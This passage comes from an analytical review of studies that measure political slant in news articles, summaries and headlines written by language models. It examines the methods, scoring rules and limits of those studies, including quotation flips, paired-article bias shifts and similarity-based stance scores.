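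Mistral Chat received the same summary and the version of the prompt that specified no political leaning. Its article is coherent, but it opens with "widespread protests and public outcry over police brutality and institutionalized racism", none of which is in the summary, and ends with calls for reform and an independent investigation. The journalist's original opened with a 21-year-old man whom recruiters had signed up straight after he spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. The summary contained much less than a full article, and Mistral Chat added its own political context to fill the gap. One example can't show how often this happened, but it does show that slant can enter an article this way without being requested.

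Most instruction-tuned models produced their most left-leaning articles with the left-wing prompt and their most right-leaning articles with the right-wing one. The left-wing prompt clearly shifted articles to the left, but the right-wing prompt made only a few models, including Llama 2-Chat, write articles to the right of the human originals. Trhlik and Stenetorp conclude that it is harder to get the models to write from the right than from the left.

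The paper describes the other models' right-wing articles as centrist, but a shift of zero means only that an article scores the same as its original. Part of the asymmetry could also come from the scoring, if the classifiers are worse at recognising right-wing text when a machine has written it, though Llama 2-Chat's results show that they could detect at least some machine-written right-wing text.

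The differences between topics were less regular. With the left-wing prompt, articles on religion and LGBT issues shifted most, and those on politics and business hardly shifted. With no leaning in the prompt, articles on politics shifted furthest left. Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that models limit their bias on politics when a prompt openly asks for it, but not when the request seems ordinary. Averaged over all models and scoring methods, LGBT issues and guns had the largest shifts and sport the smallest. The small shift for sport is reassuring because a reliable method should find little political slant in match reports.

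### The models as judges of each other

Because trained classifiers have their own biases, Trhlik and Stenetorp repeated the scoring with five of the models as judges: GPT-3.5, Llama 2-Chat, Gemma Instruct, Mistral and Mistral Chat. Each model listed clues in the article, reasoned from them and labelled the article left-wing, centrist or right-wing. The researchers counted these labels as −1, 0 and 1 and, as before, subtracted the original article's score from the generated article's. A generated article labelled left-wing has a shift of −1 if its original was labelled centrist.

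On a balanced sample of human articles, where guessing would get a third right, GPT-3.5 matched 56.2% of the labels, Llama 2-Chat 50.4%, Mistral Chat 47.3%, Gemma Instruct 46.9% and Mistral 41.1%. The trained classifiers also scored low, at about 50% to 55%. An average over thousands of articles can still be informative if the errors are random, because errors to the left and right then largely cancel.

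The judges confirmed the main results. The instruction-tuned models again shifted left, the base models stayed close to the originals, and the right-wing prompt had an even weaker effect than before. However, the judges and the classifiers disagreed on individual topics. With the left-wing prompt, the judges found the strongest leftward shift in sport, the control category.

To compare the judges with each other, the researchers took the shift that one judge measured and subtracted the average shift across all judges:

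classification bias = shift measured by one judge − average shift measured by all judges

If the average shift across judges were −0.20 for a set of articles and Llama 2-Chat's scores gave +0.05, Llama 2-Chat's classification bias would be +0.25. GPT-3.5 and Gemma Instruct stayed close to the average, while the two Mistral judges tended to score articles further left. Llama 2-Chat had the largest bias and scored every model's articles too far right, especially its own.

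A judge that scores everything too far right makes the same error on the human and the generated article, so subtracting one score from the other should remove it. Classification bias is calculated after that subtraction, so Llama 2-Chat's bias means that, compared with the other judges, it treated machine-written text differently from human text. Pairing the articles can't correct this error, and a trained classifier could make it too, so agreement between these two quite different kinds of instrument supports the leftward shift more strongly than either result alone.

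Each judge also showed its usual bias more strongly when scoring its own articles. Trhlik and Stenetorp take this as a sign that models recognise their own writing to a limited extent. With five judges, the pattern is only suggestive, but it's a good reason not to rely solely on a model's scores for its own articles.

### What the pairing leaves out

The experiment cannot detect slant that a model passes on from the summary it is given. For example, a summary of Version B might read, "Divided Millford council imposes rent controls on owners a year after building applications fell." A model that faithfully expands this sentence will write an article that leans right, but its bias shift will be close to zero because the original also leans right. The method measures only the slant that a model adds or removes. Slant that is passed on could matter just as much in a newsroom, where a journalist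 may give a model notes and ask for a draft.

The summaries also provide little basis for studying source selection. A journalist covering the Millford story could interview a nurse and a landlord and decide whom to quote, but a model given only two or three sentences has to invent people or leave them out. The experiment therefore mainly tests framing and wording.

The two articles in a pair also differ in length. The models wrote about 250 words, which Trhlik and Stenetorp consider too short for a publishable article. The originals could run to 8,000 characters, but the scoring methods processed at most 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters. For the longest originals, the researchers therefore compared a complete generated article with the first quarter of a human one. If a journalist gave the other side's case in the second half, the score would not have reflected it.

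Many of the stories were also old when the models retold them. The recruitment story dates from the Iraq war, and another example reports that airline punctuality in 2012 was the best since 2003. GPT-4 changed this to the best "in nearly two decades". Some of the measured shift may reflect changes in political language between when the journalists wrote and when the models were trained. Using recent news stories for the comparison would avoid this.

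The topic results are weaker than the overall ones because the articles were sorted only roughly into categories. The recruitment story is filed under guns, and an example under ecology is about one fuel company buying another. Trhlik and Stenetorp acknowledge that a single category can oversimplify an article, though they found that most classifications matched their expectations.

### Evidence from newer models

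No one appears to have replicated this experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to study political slant in generated news, but with other designs. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) give recent models about 3,000 political prompts and score the answers for source quality, accuracy and neutrality, but they don't pair the answers with human articles. Yoo and Shin had models write news articles, but from sets of opinions that the researchers controlled.

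The closest recent comparison, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), compares 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets with summaries by the AI features built into the web browsers Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. A language model placed every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

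On average across the browsers, 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, and nearly 95% of the neutral articles got a neutral one. Chrome and Comet toned down both sides about equally often. Edge toned down 53% of the right-leaning articles and 34% of the left-leaning ones.

Edge's summaries are a real case like the invented one in which Version B became a neutral article. Edge moved about 1,310 of the 2,477 right-leaning articles leftwards towards the centre, and about 990 of the 2,919 left-leaning articles rightwards. A study that reported only the average bias shift could have concluded that Edge's summaries shift news to the left, when most of that movement was a reduction in slant. Readers of Edge's summaries still see more of the right's slant removed than of the left's.

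All three browsers also toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, 41.2% of pro-Republican articles got a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The figures for Democrats were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. After reading examples closely, Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may simply reflect differences in how the original articles express support and criticism. If articles tend to express praise through a few warm adjectives and criticism through the reported facts, a summary will lose the praise first.

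Summarising is an easier test of neutrality than writing an article from a few sentences, because the facts and quotations are already there and a short summary has less room for loaded language. Model judges also tend to overuse the centre label. Xia and colleagues' results show that current products often reduce slant in news they are given, but not what slant the same models add when they write the article themselves.

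Language models may not all lean the same way. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which four models wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. The researchers measured how similar each summary was to left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same event. GPT's summaries were slightly closer to the left and Gemini's closer to the right.

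*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports on language models' summaries of news collections with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so an even-handed model should produce about a third of each. The smaller Qwen2.5 models produced 44% to 54% left-leaning text, while two of the Gemma-3 models produced 62.5% and 65.6% right-leaning text. All the models produced too little centrist text. A scoring method that seldom assigns the centre label could explain that shortage, but it would not explain why the Qwen and Gemma models lean in opposite directions.

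The Gemma results are a particular reason not to extend the 2024 findings to newer models. Gemma Instruct had the least slant of the instruction-tuned models in Trhlik and Stenetorp's experiment, but its successors produced the most right-leaning summaries in this one. The contrast doesn't prove that the Gemma family changed, because the tasks differ. Still, it makes GPT-4's leftward shift in 2023 a poor basis for predicting how a current model will write the news.

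## Experiments that control the opinions an article must quote

Unlike Trhlik and Stenetorp, Yoo and Shin gave each model ten people to quote and controlled how many took each side. Because they knew what each person had said, they could also check whether an article reported it correctly. Seven models wrote 10,850 articles this way.

### Ten people with known opinions

The opinions came from 13,855 pairs of statements that Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Each pair gives a left-wing and a right-wing position on the same topic. Yoo and Shin kept the 31 topics with enough pairs, including gun control, taxation, immigration and the death penalty.

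They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each statement as two interview remarks, one explicit and one implicit. An explicit right-wing remark on abortion is "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." The implicit version is "I think society should do more to defend those who cannot speak for themselves."

For each set of articles, the researchers drew ten remarks on one topic, with left-wing and right-wing remarks in a ratio of 1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 or 9:1. The remarks were either all explicit or all implicit. They shuffled the remarks and gave the speakers names from Alex to Julia. The model saw the names and remarks but no political labels, and it had no event to report.

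Each model wrote five articles for every combination of topic, ratio and wording, which came to 1,550 articles per model. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 (32B and 72B), Mistral Small 24B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The instructions differed greatly from an ordinary request for news. Yoo and Shin describe the model's role as that of a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality", but their full prompt is more strongly worded. It tells the model to act as "a news reporter who does not strive for neutral coverage", gives it a personal stance and requests "engaging, persuasive, or even polarizing articles". The model could leave out, play down or rewrite remarks to suit that stance, but it had to reproduce direct quotations word for word and label any paraphrases.

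### Scoring an article

GPT-4o acted as the model judge. It labelled the headline, the overall narrative and the view that the article gave to each person quoted. The researchers turned these labels into points:

total = headline + narrative + sum over the people quoted

The headline and the narrative each count −2 if left-wing, 0 if neutral and +2 if right-wing. A left-leaning person quoted with a left-wing view counts −1, and a right-leaning person quoted with a right-wing view counts +1. If the article attributes a left-wing view to a right-leaning person, that person counts −3, and the reverse counts +3. Yoo and Shin chose the heavier weight because they consider distortion worse than a simple lean. The article is classed as left-wing if the total is below zero, right-wing if it is above zero, and neutral only if it is zero.

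The label gives the direction of an article's slant but not its strength. Suppose an article on the Millford rent limit has a neutral headline and narrative and accurately quotes two tenants in favour and one landlord against. It scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 and counts as left. An article with a left-wing headline, a left-wing narrative and a landlord falsely presented as a supporter scores −2 − 2 − 3 = −7 and also counts as left.

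The arithmetic also limits which articles can score as neutral. The headline and narrative scores are always even, and each person's score is odd. An article that quotes one, three or five people therefore has an odd total, which can't be zero, however fair the article is.

### Which side the articles favoured

GPT-3.5 wrote 798 left, 172 neutral and 580 right articles. The table gives the counts for all seven models, along with the share of neutral articles when the ten remarks were evenly split.

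| Model | Left | Neutral | Right | Neutral with 5:5 input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 798 | 172 | 580 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 766 | 51 | 733 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 753 | 77 | 720 | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 760 | 77 | 713 | 9.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 795 | 60 | 695 | 8.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 738 | 173 | 639 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 963 | 47 | 540 | 6.5% |

Yoo and Shin contrast DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 62% of whose articles leaned left, with GPT-4o, 47% of whose articles leaned right. Slightly more of GPT-4o's articles (49%) leaned left, although the contrast makes it sound right-leaning. Right-leaning articles were the larger group on 16 of its 31 topics, and left-leaning articles on the other 15.

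Across the five ratios, each model received as many left-wing remarks as right-wing ones, so a model that followed its material would write equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles. All seven models wrote more left-wing articles. For GPT-4o and both Qwen models, the difference is small enough to be chance. The differences for Mistral Small and Mixtral are larger but hard to judge, because each model wrote its five articles in a single reply, and writing them together may have led it to vary their stance. The differences for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill are much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

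With evenly split remarks, only about 11% of the articles were neutral on average. Yoo and Shin conclude that balanced material isn't enough to make a model write a neutral article. But they told the models not to aim for neutrality, and their scoring rule excluded every article that quoted an odd number of people. GPT-4o quoted about two people per article on average, so many of its articles probably quoted one or three. So the 11% is a poor guide to how often these models would write neutral news if asked. The balance between left and right is more informative, because the scoring rule treats both sides alike.

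### When one side is outnumbered

Yoo and Shin also measured whether a model keeps writing for one side when most of the people it can quote are on the other:

Δ = P(left article | left-wing remarks in the minority) − P(right article | right-wing remarks in the minority)

Suppose a model writes a left article 30% of the time when left-wing remarks are in the minority, and a right article 20% of the time when right-wing remarks are. Its score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which means it sides with a left-wing minority more often than with a right-wing one. A model scores zero if it always sides with the majority, or if it ignores the remarks and writes equal numbers of left and right articles.

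DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 0.254, GPT-3.5 0.161, Mistral Small 0.071, Mixtral 0.063, Qwen2.5 72B 0.037, Qwen2.5 32B 0.025 and GPT-4o −0.008. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero only for the first three. Mixtral is borderline, because its interval runs from −0.009 to 0.134 but a separate significance test found a difference.

Yoo and Shin say these four models show "selective compliance", meaning that they amplify minority views that match their own leaning but otherwise conform to the majority. But a single behaviour could also produce positive scores, because a model that generally follows the majority with a constant push to the left would write more left-leaning articles in both situations. The measure shows that the leftward tilt of DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GPT-3.5 persists when their material leans the other way, but not how the tilt works.

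### Quotations that reverse the speaker's view

The study's most striking result concerns stance-flipped quotations, which give a speaker the opposite of the view they expressed. Suppose that Hannah, one of ten people interviewed in Millford, says, "Owners should set their own rents. A limit will stop anyone building here." A model then writes:

> Even Hannah, who has watched rents climb for years, says the town "can't wait any longer" for a limit.

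Hannah opposed the limit, but the article presents her as a supporter. This right-to-left flip strengthens the article's case more than leaving her out would, because readers will think she agrees with it.

GPT-4o, as the judge, found flips in 33% to 38% of quotations, depending on the model. The next table gives each model's rate and the share of its flips that ran from right to left. The two middle columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often each model flipped the people it quoted from each side.

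| Model | All quotations flipped | Left-leaning people flipped | Right-leaning people flipped | Right-to-left share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.4% | 34.7% | 41.8% | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.4% | 32.8% | 36.0% | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.7% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 0.539 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.4% | 31.5% | 35.3% | 0.532 |
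| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 34.0% | 22.8% | 44.9% | 0.668 |

Two-thirds of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's flips were from right to left. The share was close to half for most of the other models, and for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B it did not differ reliably from half.

Yoo and Shin report that all the models except Qwen2.5 32B quoted left-leaning people more often than right-leaning ones. That comparison leaves out people whom the articles quoted with the opposite of their own view. When those people are counted on their original side, all seven models quoted slightly more right-leaning people than left-leaning ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, for example, quoted 1,898 people from the right and 1,853 from the left. Taken at face value, the models chose people about evenly from both sides, and the slant came from the views the articles gave them.

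Flips also tended to go in the direction of the article's slant. About 63% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's left articles contained a right-to-left flip, while 50% of its right articles contained a left-to-right one. The gap was 3 to 8 percentage points for the other models. Yoo and Shin interpret this as models distorting quotations to strengthen a narrative they already favour. But a flip counts for three points, which is often enough to decide an article's label, so the scoring rule makes an article more likely to be labelled as leaning the same way as its flips. The gap between left and right articles may simply reflect that right-to-left flips were more common overall.

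### Distortion or mixed-up names

A model can produce a flip by attributing an accurate quote to the wrong person. If Brian wants a rent limit and Hannah opposes one, and the article prints his exact words under her name, the judge records a right-to-left flip. This misleads readers about Hannah as badly as changing her words would, but it comes from careless attribution and would be much easier to fix.

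Mixed-up names could account for many of the flips. If a model chose remarks in proportion to the ratio it received but attached the names at random, a remark from one side would get a name from the other 18% of the time at a 1:9 ratio (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), 42% at 3:7 and 50% at 5:5. The average over all five ratios would be 34%, which is close to the flip rates of six of the seven models (33.2% to 35.6%).

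Attaching names to quotations at random would also explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill appears to have quoted both sides equally while writing mostly left-wing articles. Regardless of the names attached, 61% of its quotations expressed a left-wing view, compared with 51% of GPT-4o's. On this reading, DeepSeek-R1-Distill did choose more left-wing material, but the random names made its choices look balanced.

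GPT-4o seems unlikely to have mixed up ten short remarks so completely. A mismatch between names and leanings in the list the judge received would produce the same figures, in which case many of the flips would not be real. The close match may also be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that models quoted each side in proportion and quoted about as many people at every ratio. Comparing each quotation with the ten original remarks would settle the question, and so would checking the flip rate at each ratio. If names were attached at random, there would be nearly three times as many flips at 5:5 as at 1:9.

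Yoo and Shin argue that the experiment did not force the flips, because if it had, the flip rates would be nearly identical across models, and they differ significantly. That difference comes almost entirely from GPT-3.5. The rates of the other six models differ no more than expected by chance.

Vague wording is another possible cause. The judge had to place every quoted person on the left or the right, and the implicit remark about defending "those who cannot speak for themselves" could be read as a plea for refugees or animals. Fulay and colleagues found some evidence that the right-wing statements were less distinct. The small model Gemma 2B, which they used to check the collection, gave left-wing statements an average probability of 0.814 of being liberal, but right-wing statements only 0.645 of being conservative. This could produce extra right-to-left flips. However, GPT-3.5 recognised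 nearly all the statements in a sample from both sides, so part of the gap may be due to Gemma's limits.

The results for explicit remarks also count against vagueness as the main cause. All seven models produced more flips with explicit remarks than with implicit ones, from 11 more for DeepSeek-R1-Distill to 153 more for GPT-3.5. If the judge were mostly misreading vague remarks, the implicit ones should have produced more flips. However, these are counts rather than rates, so the difference may be due to the models quoting more people when the remarks were explicit.

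### The role, the statements and the judge

The prompt is the main reason these results may not apply to ordinary news. Yoo and Shin still attribute the slant to the models rather than the prompt, because two statistical tests showed that no model wrote equal numbers of left, neutral and right articles and that the proportions differed between models.

Neither test can establish that. Equal thirds are an odd benchmark when the prompt discourages neutral articles and the scoring makes them rare. A prompt can also push every model to the left, some further than others. The paper's limitations section is more cautious, noting that a different role might produce different patterns.

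The wording of the role could favour the left in a less obvious way. It offered the model a stance "strongly pro" or "strongly anti" the topic, and "pro" is the left-wing position on most of the 31 topics with clear sides, such as gun control, labour unions, the minimum wage and renewable energy. The death penalty is the clearest exception. A model that tends to write in favour of whatever topic it is given would therefore score as left-leaning.

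Another writing task provides some evidence of such a tendency. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. The topics included abortion, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shift wasn't simply to the left. The researchers counted only posts that stayed on their original side, so the result shows that a model can change the strength of an opinion without reversing it. The points system for news articles would miss such a change in a quotation.

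Another problem is that GPT-3.5 may have written the left-wing remarks more convincingly, which could make them easier to build an article from. Yoo and Shin acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have added its own bias when it rewrote the statements. All seven models worked from the same collection, so such bias is a weaker explanation for why DeepSeek-R1-Distill leaned so much further left than GPT-4o.

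The result for GPT-4o is less certain because it scored its own articles. To support using GPT-4o as the judge, Yoo and Shin cite a check in which two people scored 150 articles. Their scores agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.96 or higher on every component, and the overall label differed for only two articles.

All 150 articles were about immigration and were written by Qwen2.5 72B from explicit remarks. The researchers restricted the sample this way to test whether GPT-4o followed their rules when differences in style could not affect the result. The check supports that claim for this sample, but it does not show that GPT-4o handles implicit remarks correctly or evaluates its own articles fairly. If the two people used the same list of names and leanings as GPT-4o, they would also have repeated any error in it.

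### Real speakers and an ordinary request

Parliamentary debates allow a similar test without invented people or a partisan role. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model, Qwen3, reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary, and the researchers measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

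Scoring each speaker separately matters because ordinary measures of summary quality change little when speakers' positions are swapped. Cunningham and colleagues swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent in an invented debate about spending on doughnuts. The usual score for the whole summary fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, while their speaker-by-speaker score fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

The two Claude models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately than other speakers, after the researchers controlled for when each person spoke. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, showed a similar gap, but only when it first summarised every speech separately. Its ordinary summaries left out so many speakers that the researchers could not measure a party difference, and the same was true of the small Gemma 3 model.

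The party gap came mainly from omission. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said, but they did not misrepresent the other speakers to a similar degree. Yoo and Shin's counts show nearly the reverse pattern, with the people quoted evenly split and the slant in the views attributed to them. The tasks differ, and summarising a speech gives a model less reason to change what was said than an instruction to write polarising news does. But the contrast is a good reason not to assume that models reverse a third of the quotations in ordinary news writing.

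The debates are also limited as evidence because they are about twenty years old, and left-of-centre speeches may have been easier to condense for reasons unrelated to politics. Cunningham and colleagues had no summaries by journalists for comparison, so a human reporter might have given more space to the same parties too.

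## Headlines and event reports: stance, frames and word choice

An article on the Millford rent limit can cover both the tenants and the owners, but a headline usually has room for only one of them. "Council shields tenants from rent rises" and "Council caps what owners can charge" are both accurate, and the writer has to choose. That choice makes headlines useful for measuring slant. They are also short enough for any classifier to process whole, and a model can quickly write thousands of them, all about the same length.

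*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) notes that newsrooms already use language models for headlines, and that people often read a headline without the article. In its evaluation, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote headlines for published news articles. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models rewrote headlines so that opposing readers would find them less biased. Both tasks start from an existing story. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models only a topic, so the models chose both the events and how to describe them.

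### Measuring stance by similarity

Bang and colleagues tested eleven open instruction-tuned models: Llama 2-Chat (7B and 13B), Vicuna (13B and 33B), Yi (6B and 34B), Falcon (7B and 40B), Solar 10B, Mistral 7B and Jais 13B. All of them date from 2023, so the results describe an early generation of models.

The researchers picked four events and ten issues, such as immigration, gun control and the death penalty. Their prompt was "Write 10 news headlines about the topic of", followed by the topic. It did not mention a side. They collected 1,000 headlines on each topic from each model.

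To determine which side these headlines took, the researchers had each model write its own examples that clearly took a side, called anchors. They used the same prompt with a side added, such as "Pro same-sex marriage" or "Anti same-sex marriage". One supporting anchor reads "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry", and an opposing one reads "Same-Sex Marriage Undermines the Sanctity of Marriage".

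A program called SentenceBERT then turned every headline into a list of numbers, in such a way that headlines with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. For each ordinary headline, the researchers found the most similar anchor on each side and calculated

*d*(side) = −(1/*n*) Σ sim(headline, most similar anchor on that side)

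where the sum runs over all *n* headlines. The minus sign turns similarity into a distance, so the side with the lower value is the closer one. The strength of the stance is

stance score = |*d*(pro) − *d*(anti)|

which the paper gives as a percentage. If the similarities to the two sides did not differ significantly, the researchers labelled the model neutral on that issue.

Two headlines that Falcon 40B wrote from the prompt without a side show how this works. The similarities in the table are invented.

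| Headline | Nearest supporting anchor | Nearest opposing anchor |
|---|---|---|
| "Same-sex marriage advocates celebrate historic victory" | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "Critics argue that same-sex marriage undermines traditional family values" | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Here *d*(pro) is −0.65 and *d*(anti) is −0.70, so the pair is closer to the opponents, with a stance score of 5%. The score is low because the two headlines lean heavily in opposite directions and largely cancel out. A low score, like an even split in España-Bonet's study, therefore doesn't show that the individual headlines are neutral. Over all its headlines on same-sex marriage, Falcon 40B had a stance score of 19%, on the supporters' side.

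### Frames, names and tone

The stance score gives a side but doesn't show what puts a headline there. For that, Bang and colleagues measured content and style separately.

The researchers measured the headlines' content in two ways. GPT-3.5 assigned each headline to one or more of 15 general frames, including economics, morality, fairness and equality, and cultural identity. A second program identified entities, mostly people, places and organisations, and they compared how often each model mentioned these with the average for all eleven models.

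A classifier trained on political news measured style by labelling the tone towards each frequently mentioned entity as positive, negative or neutral. It would probably label Falcon's headline about a victory as positive towards the advocates and its headline about critics as negative towards same-sex marriage. But the second headline only reports what critics argue, and an outlet that disagreed with them could print it unchanged. If the classifier bases its label on the word "undermines", it attributes the critics' opinion to the writer.

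Tone classifiers can also have political biases. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which the tone rating of identical phrases changed when researchers swapped the political target. The raters in that experiment were language models, and it's unclear whether the smaller classifier in Bang's study has the same bias.

The content measure has no neutral reference point because Bang and colleagues considered it too difficult to define what an unbiased set of headlines should mention. They compared the models with each other instead. On same-sex marriage, Llama 2 7B mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, while Yi 34B mentioned it far less. Four models compared in detail used similar frames overall and differed most in how often they used the fairness and equality frame. These comparisons show differences in emphasis, but not which model,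 if any, had the right emphasis.

The people a model mentions sometimes fit its stance. Mistral, Solar and Yi 6B all leaned against the death penalty, and all often mentioned Pope Francis or the family of a murder victim. In a typical Solar headline, the Pope calls on nations to abolish the death penalty. This is a form of source selection, even in a single line, because the model could just as easily have written a headline about a prosecutor who defended the death penalty.

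### One model on different sides

Llama 2 13B shows why a single left–right score can mislead. The table gives its stance on four issues.

| Issue | Side its headlines were closer to | Stance score |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | Supporters | 23% |
| Immigration | Opponents | 14% |
| Reproductive rights | Supporters | 7.4% |
| Death penalty | Opponents | 3.2% |

In US politics, three of these positions are on the left, and opposition to immigration is on the right. Falcon 40B was on the right on immigration and reproductive rights but on the left on same-sex marriage. An average over all ten issues would depend heavily on which issues the researchers chose.

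The models also disagreed with each other on reproductive rights. Five leaned towards supporters, five towards opponents and one was neutral, with an average score of only about 3%. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes models as more liberal on this issue. The evidence for a left lean is stronger on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare reform, where the models' headlines were generally closer to the liberal side. Bang and colleagues conclude from these four issues that the models lean liberal overall.

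Neither a model's family nor its size predicted its stance. Llama 2 7B and 13B took different stances on three of the ten issues. They agreed on same-sex marriage, but the smaller model scored 3.3% and the larger 23%. Smaller models were sometimes more neutral. Yi 6B was neutral on four issues and had the weakest stances of all, averaging 4.8%.

Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue came out neutral. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because with 1,000 headlines per combination even a tiny difference in similarity can be statistically significant. The test is also less strict than it appears because the models wrote several texts in one reply, as in Yoo and Shin's experiment. The size of a score is therefore more informative than whether it differs from zero.

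### What the similarity score picks up

The score does not cleanly separate a model's slant from the news itself. Falcon 7B wrote, "Same Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 US States", which is true, but the headline resembles a supporter's headline about couples who can finally marry much more than an opponent's about the sanctity of marriage. Llama 2 13B mentioned legalisation in 32% of its headlines on same-sex marriage, compared with 15% for the 7B version, which may explain much of the gap between their scores. Legalisation was the biggest news on the subject for years, and a human headline writer would have mentioned it often too.

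The immigration headlines may show the same effect in the other direction. Donald Trump was among the ten most frequent names in the immigration headlines of all but two models. A headline about his restrictions could resemble an anti-immigration anchor even if it came from an outlet that opposed them. The score still reflects framing in part, because the choice of event is part of framing. But Bang and colleagues, like España-Bonet, had no human texts on the same topics for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the models' choices of event were unusual.

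Another test in the same study supports the idea that the lean came from the choice of events. The researchers ran a classifier that detects loaded wording, whichever side it favours. Loaded wording was least common on same-sex marriage and most common on climate change. Jais used it in 0.5% of its headlines on same-sex marriage but in 18.8% of those on the death penalty. Some of the models had strong stances on same-sex marriage, so a headline can evidently be close to one side's anchors even when its wording is plain.

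Some of the headlines describe events that never happened. Jais, an Arabic and English model, wrote, "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so". The United Arab Emirates has not legalized same-sex marriage, but the headline would still shift Jais's measured stance towards that of supporters. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for invented facts. Their prompt gives the model only a topic, so the model has to recall an event or make one up, which makes this problem hard to avoid.

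Another weakness is that each model wrote its own anchors, so the two sides may not be equally extreme, as Bang and colleagues point out. If one model's anchors in favour of gun rights are fierce and another's are mild, the two models could write identical ordinary headlines and still get different scores. The researchers accepted this because a model's own anchors better reflect how it covers a topic, but it makes comparisons between models uncertain. An imbalance could also make a model with a low score appear to favour the wrong side.

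### Headlines in five Pakistani languages

Bang's prompts were in English, and many of the headlines were about the United States. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) applied a similar analysis of frames, names and tone to Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They chose eleven topics that matter in Pakistan, including blasphemy laws, the rights of religious minorities and language policy. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Chat wrote the headlines. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

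Each model wrote 1,000 headlines for and 1,000 against each topic in every language, about 440,000 in total. The prompts always specified the side, so in Bang's terms, Nadeem and colleagues collected anchors but no ordinary headlines to compare with them. Their results show how a model presents an assigned position, but not which position it would take by itself. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) similarly tests whether models can write ideologically framed text.

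GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the headlines into the same 15 frames. For each topic and side, the researchers calculated

frame ratio = headlines that use the frame / all headlines on that topic and side

If 420 of the 1,000 headlines in favour of minority rights used fairness and equality, the ratio would be 0.42. Because a headline can use several frames, the ratios can add up to more than 1. For the names in the Urdu headlines, they calculated a similar share:

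prominence = mentions of one name / mentions of all names

A sentiment classifier then labeled each mention of a name in the headlines as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers kept only the most common label for each name. This discards how common that label was. The Supreme Court would count as positive if 90% of its mentions were positive, but also if 34% were positive, 33% negative and 33% neutral.

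The models framed some topics differently. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on the morality frame, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek tended to use the policy frame. On religious minorities, Claude emphasised fairness, and GPT-4 combined fairness with morality and regulation. The topic also strongly influenced the frames. Morality dominated the headlines on blasphemy laws, fairness and equality was prominent in those on gay rights, and resources came up often in those on education.

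The table shows the average tone of each model's headlines and what the paper calls polarisation, which is higher when the tone varies more.

| Model | Average tone | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.080 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4 | +0.070 | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek | +0.060 | 0.610 |
| Gemini | +0.030 | 0.630 |

All four averages are close to zero, as expected with equal numbers of supporting and opposing headlines. DeepSeek's tone was positive in headlines for a position (35%) and negative in headlines against it (−26%). A positive tone also does not indicate a political side. For example, a headline that praises a strict blasphemy law is positive in tone and conservative in content.

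### Differences between the languages

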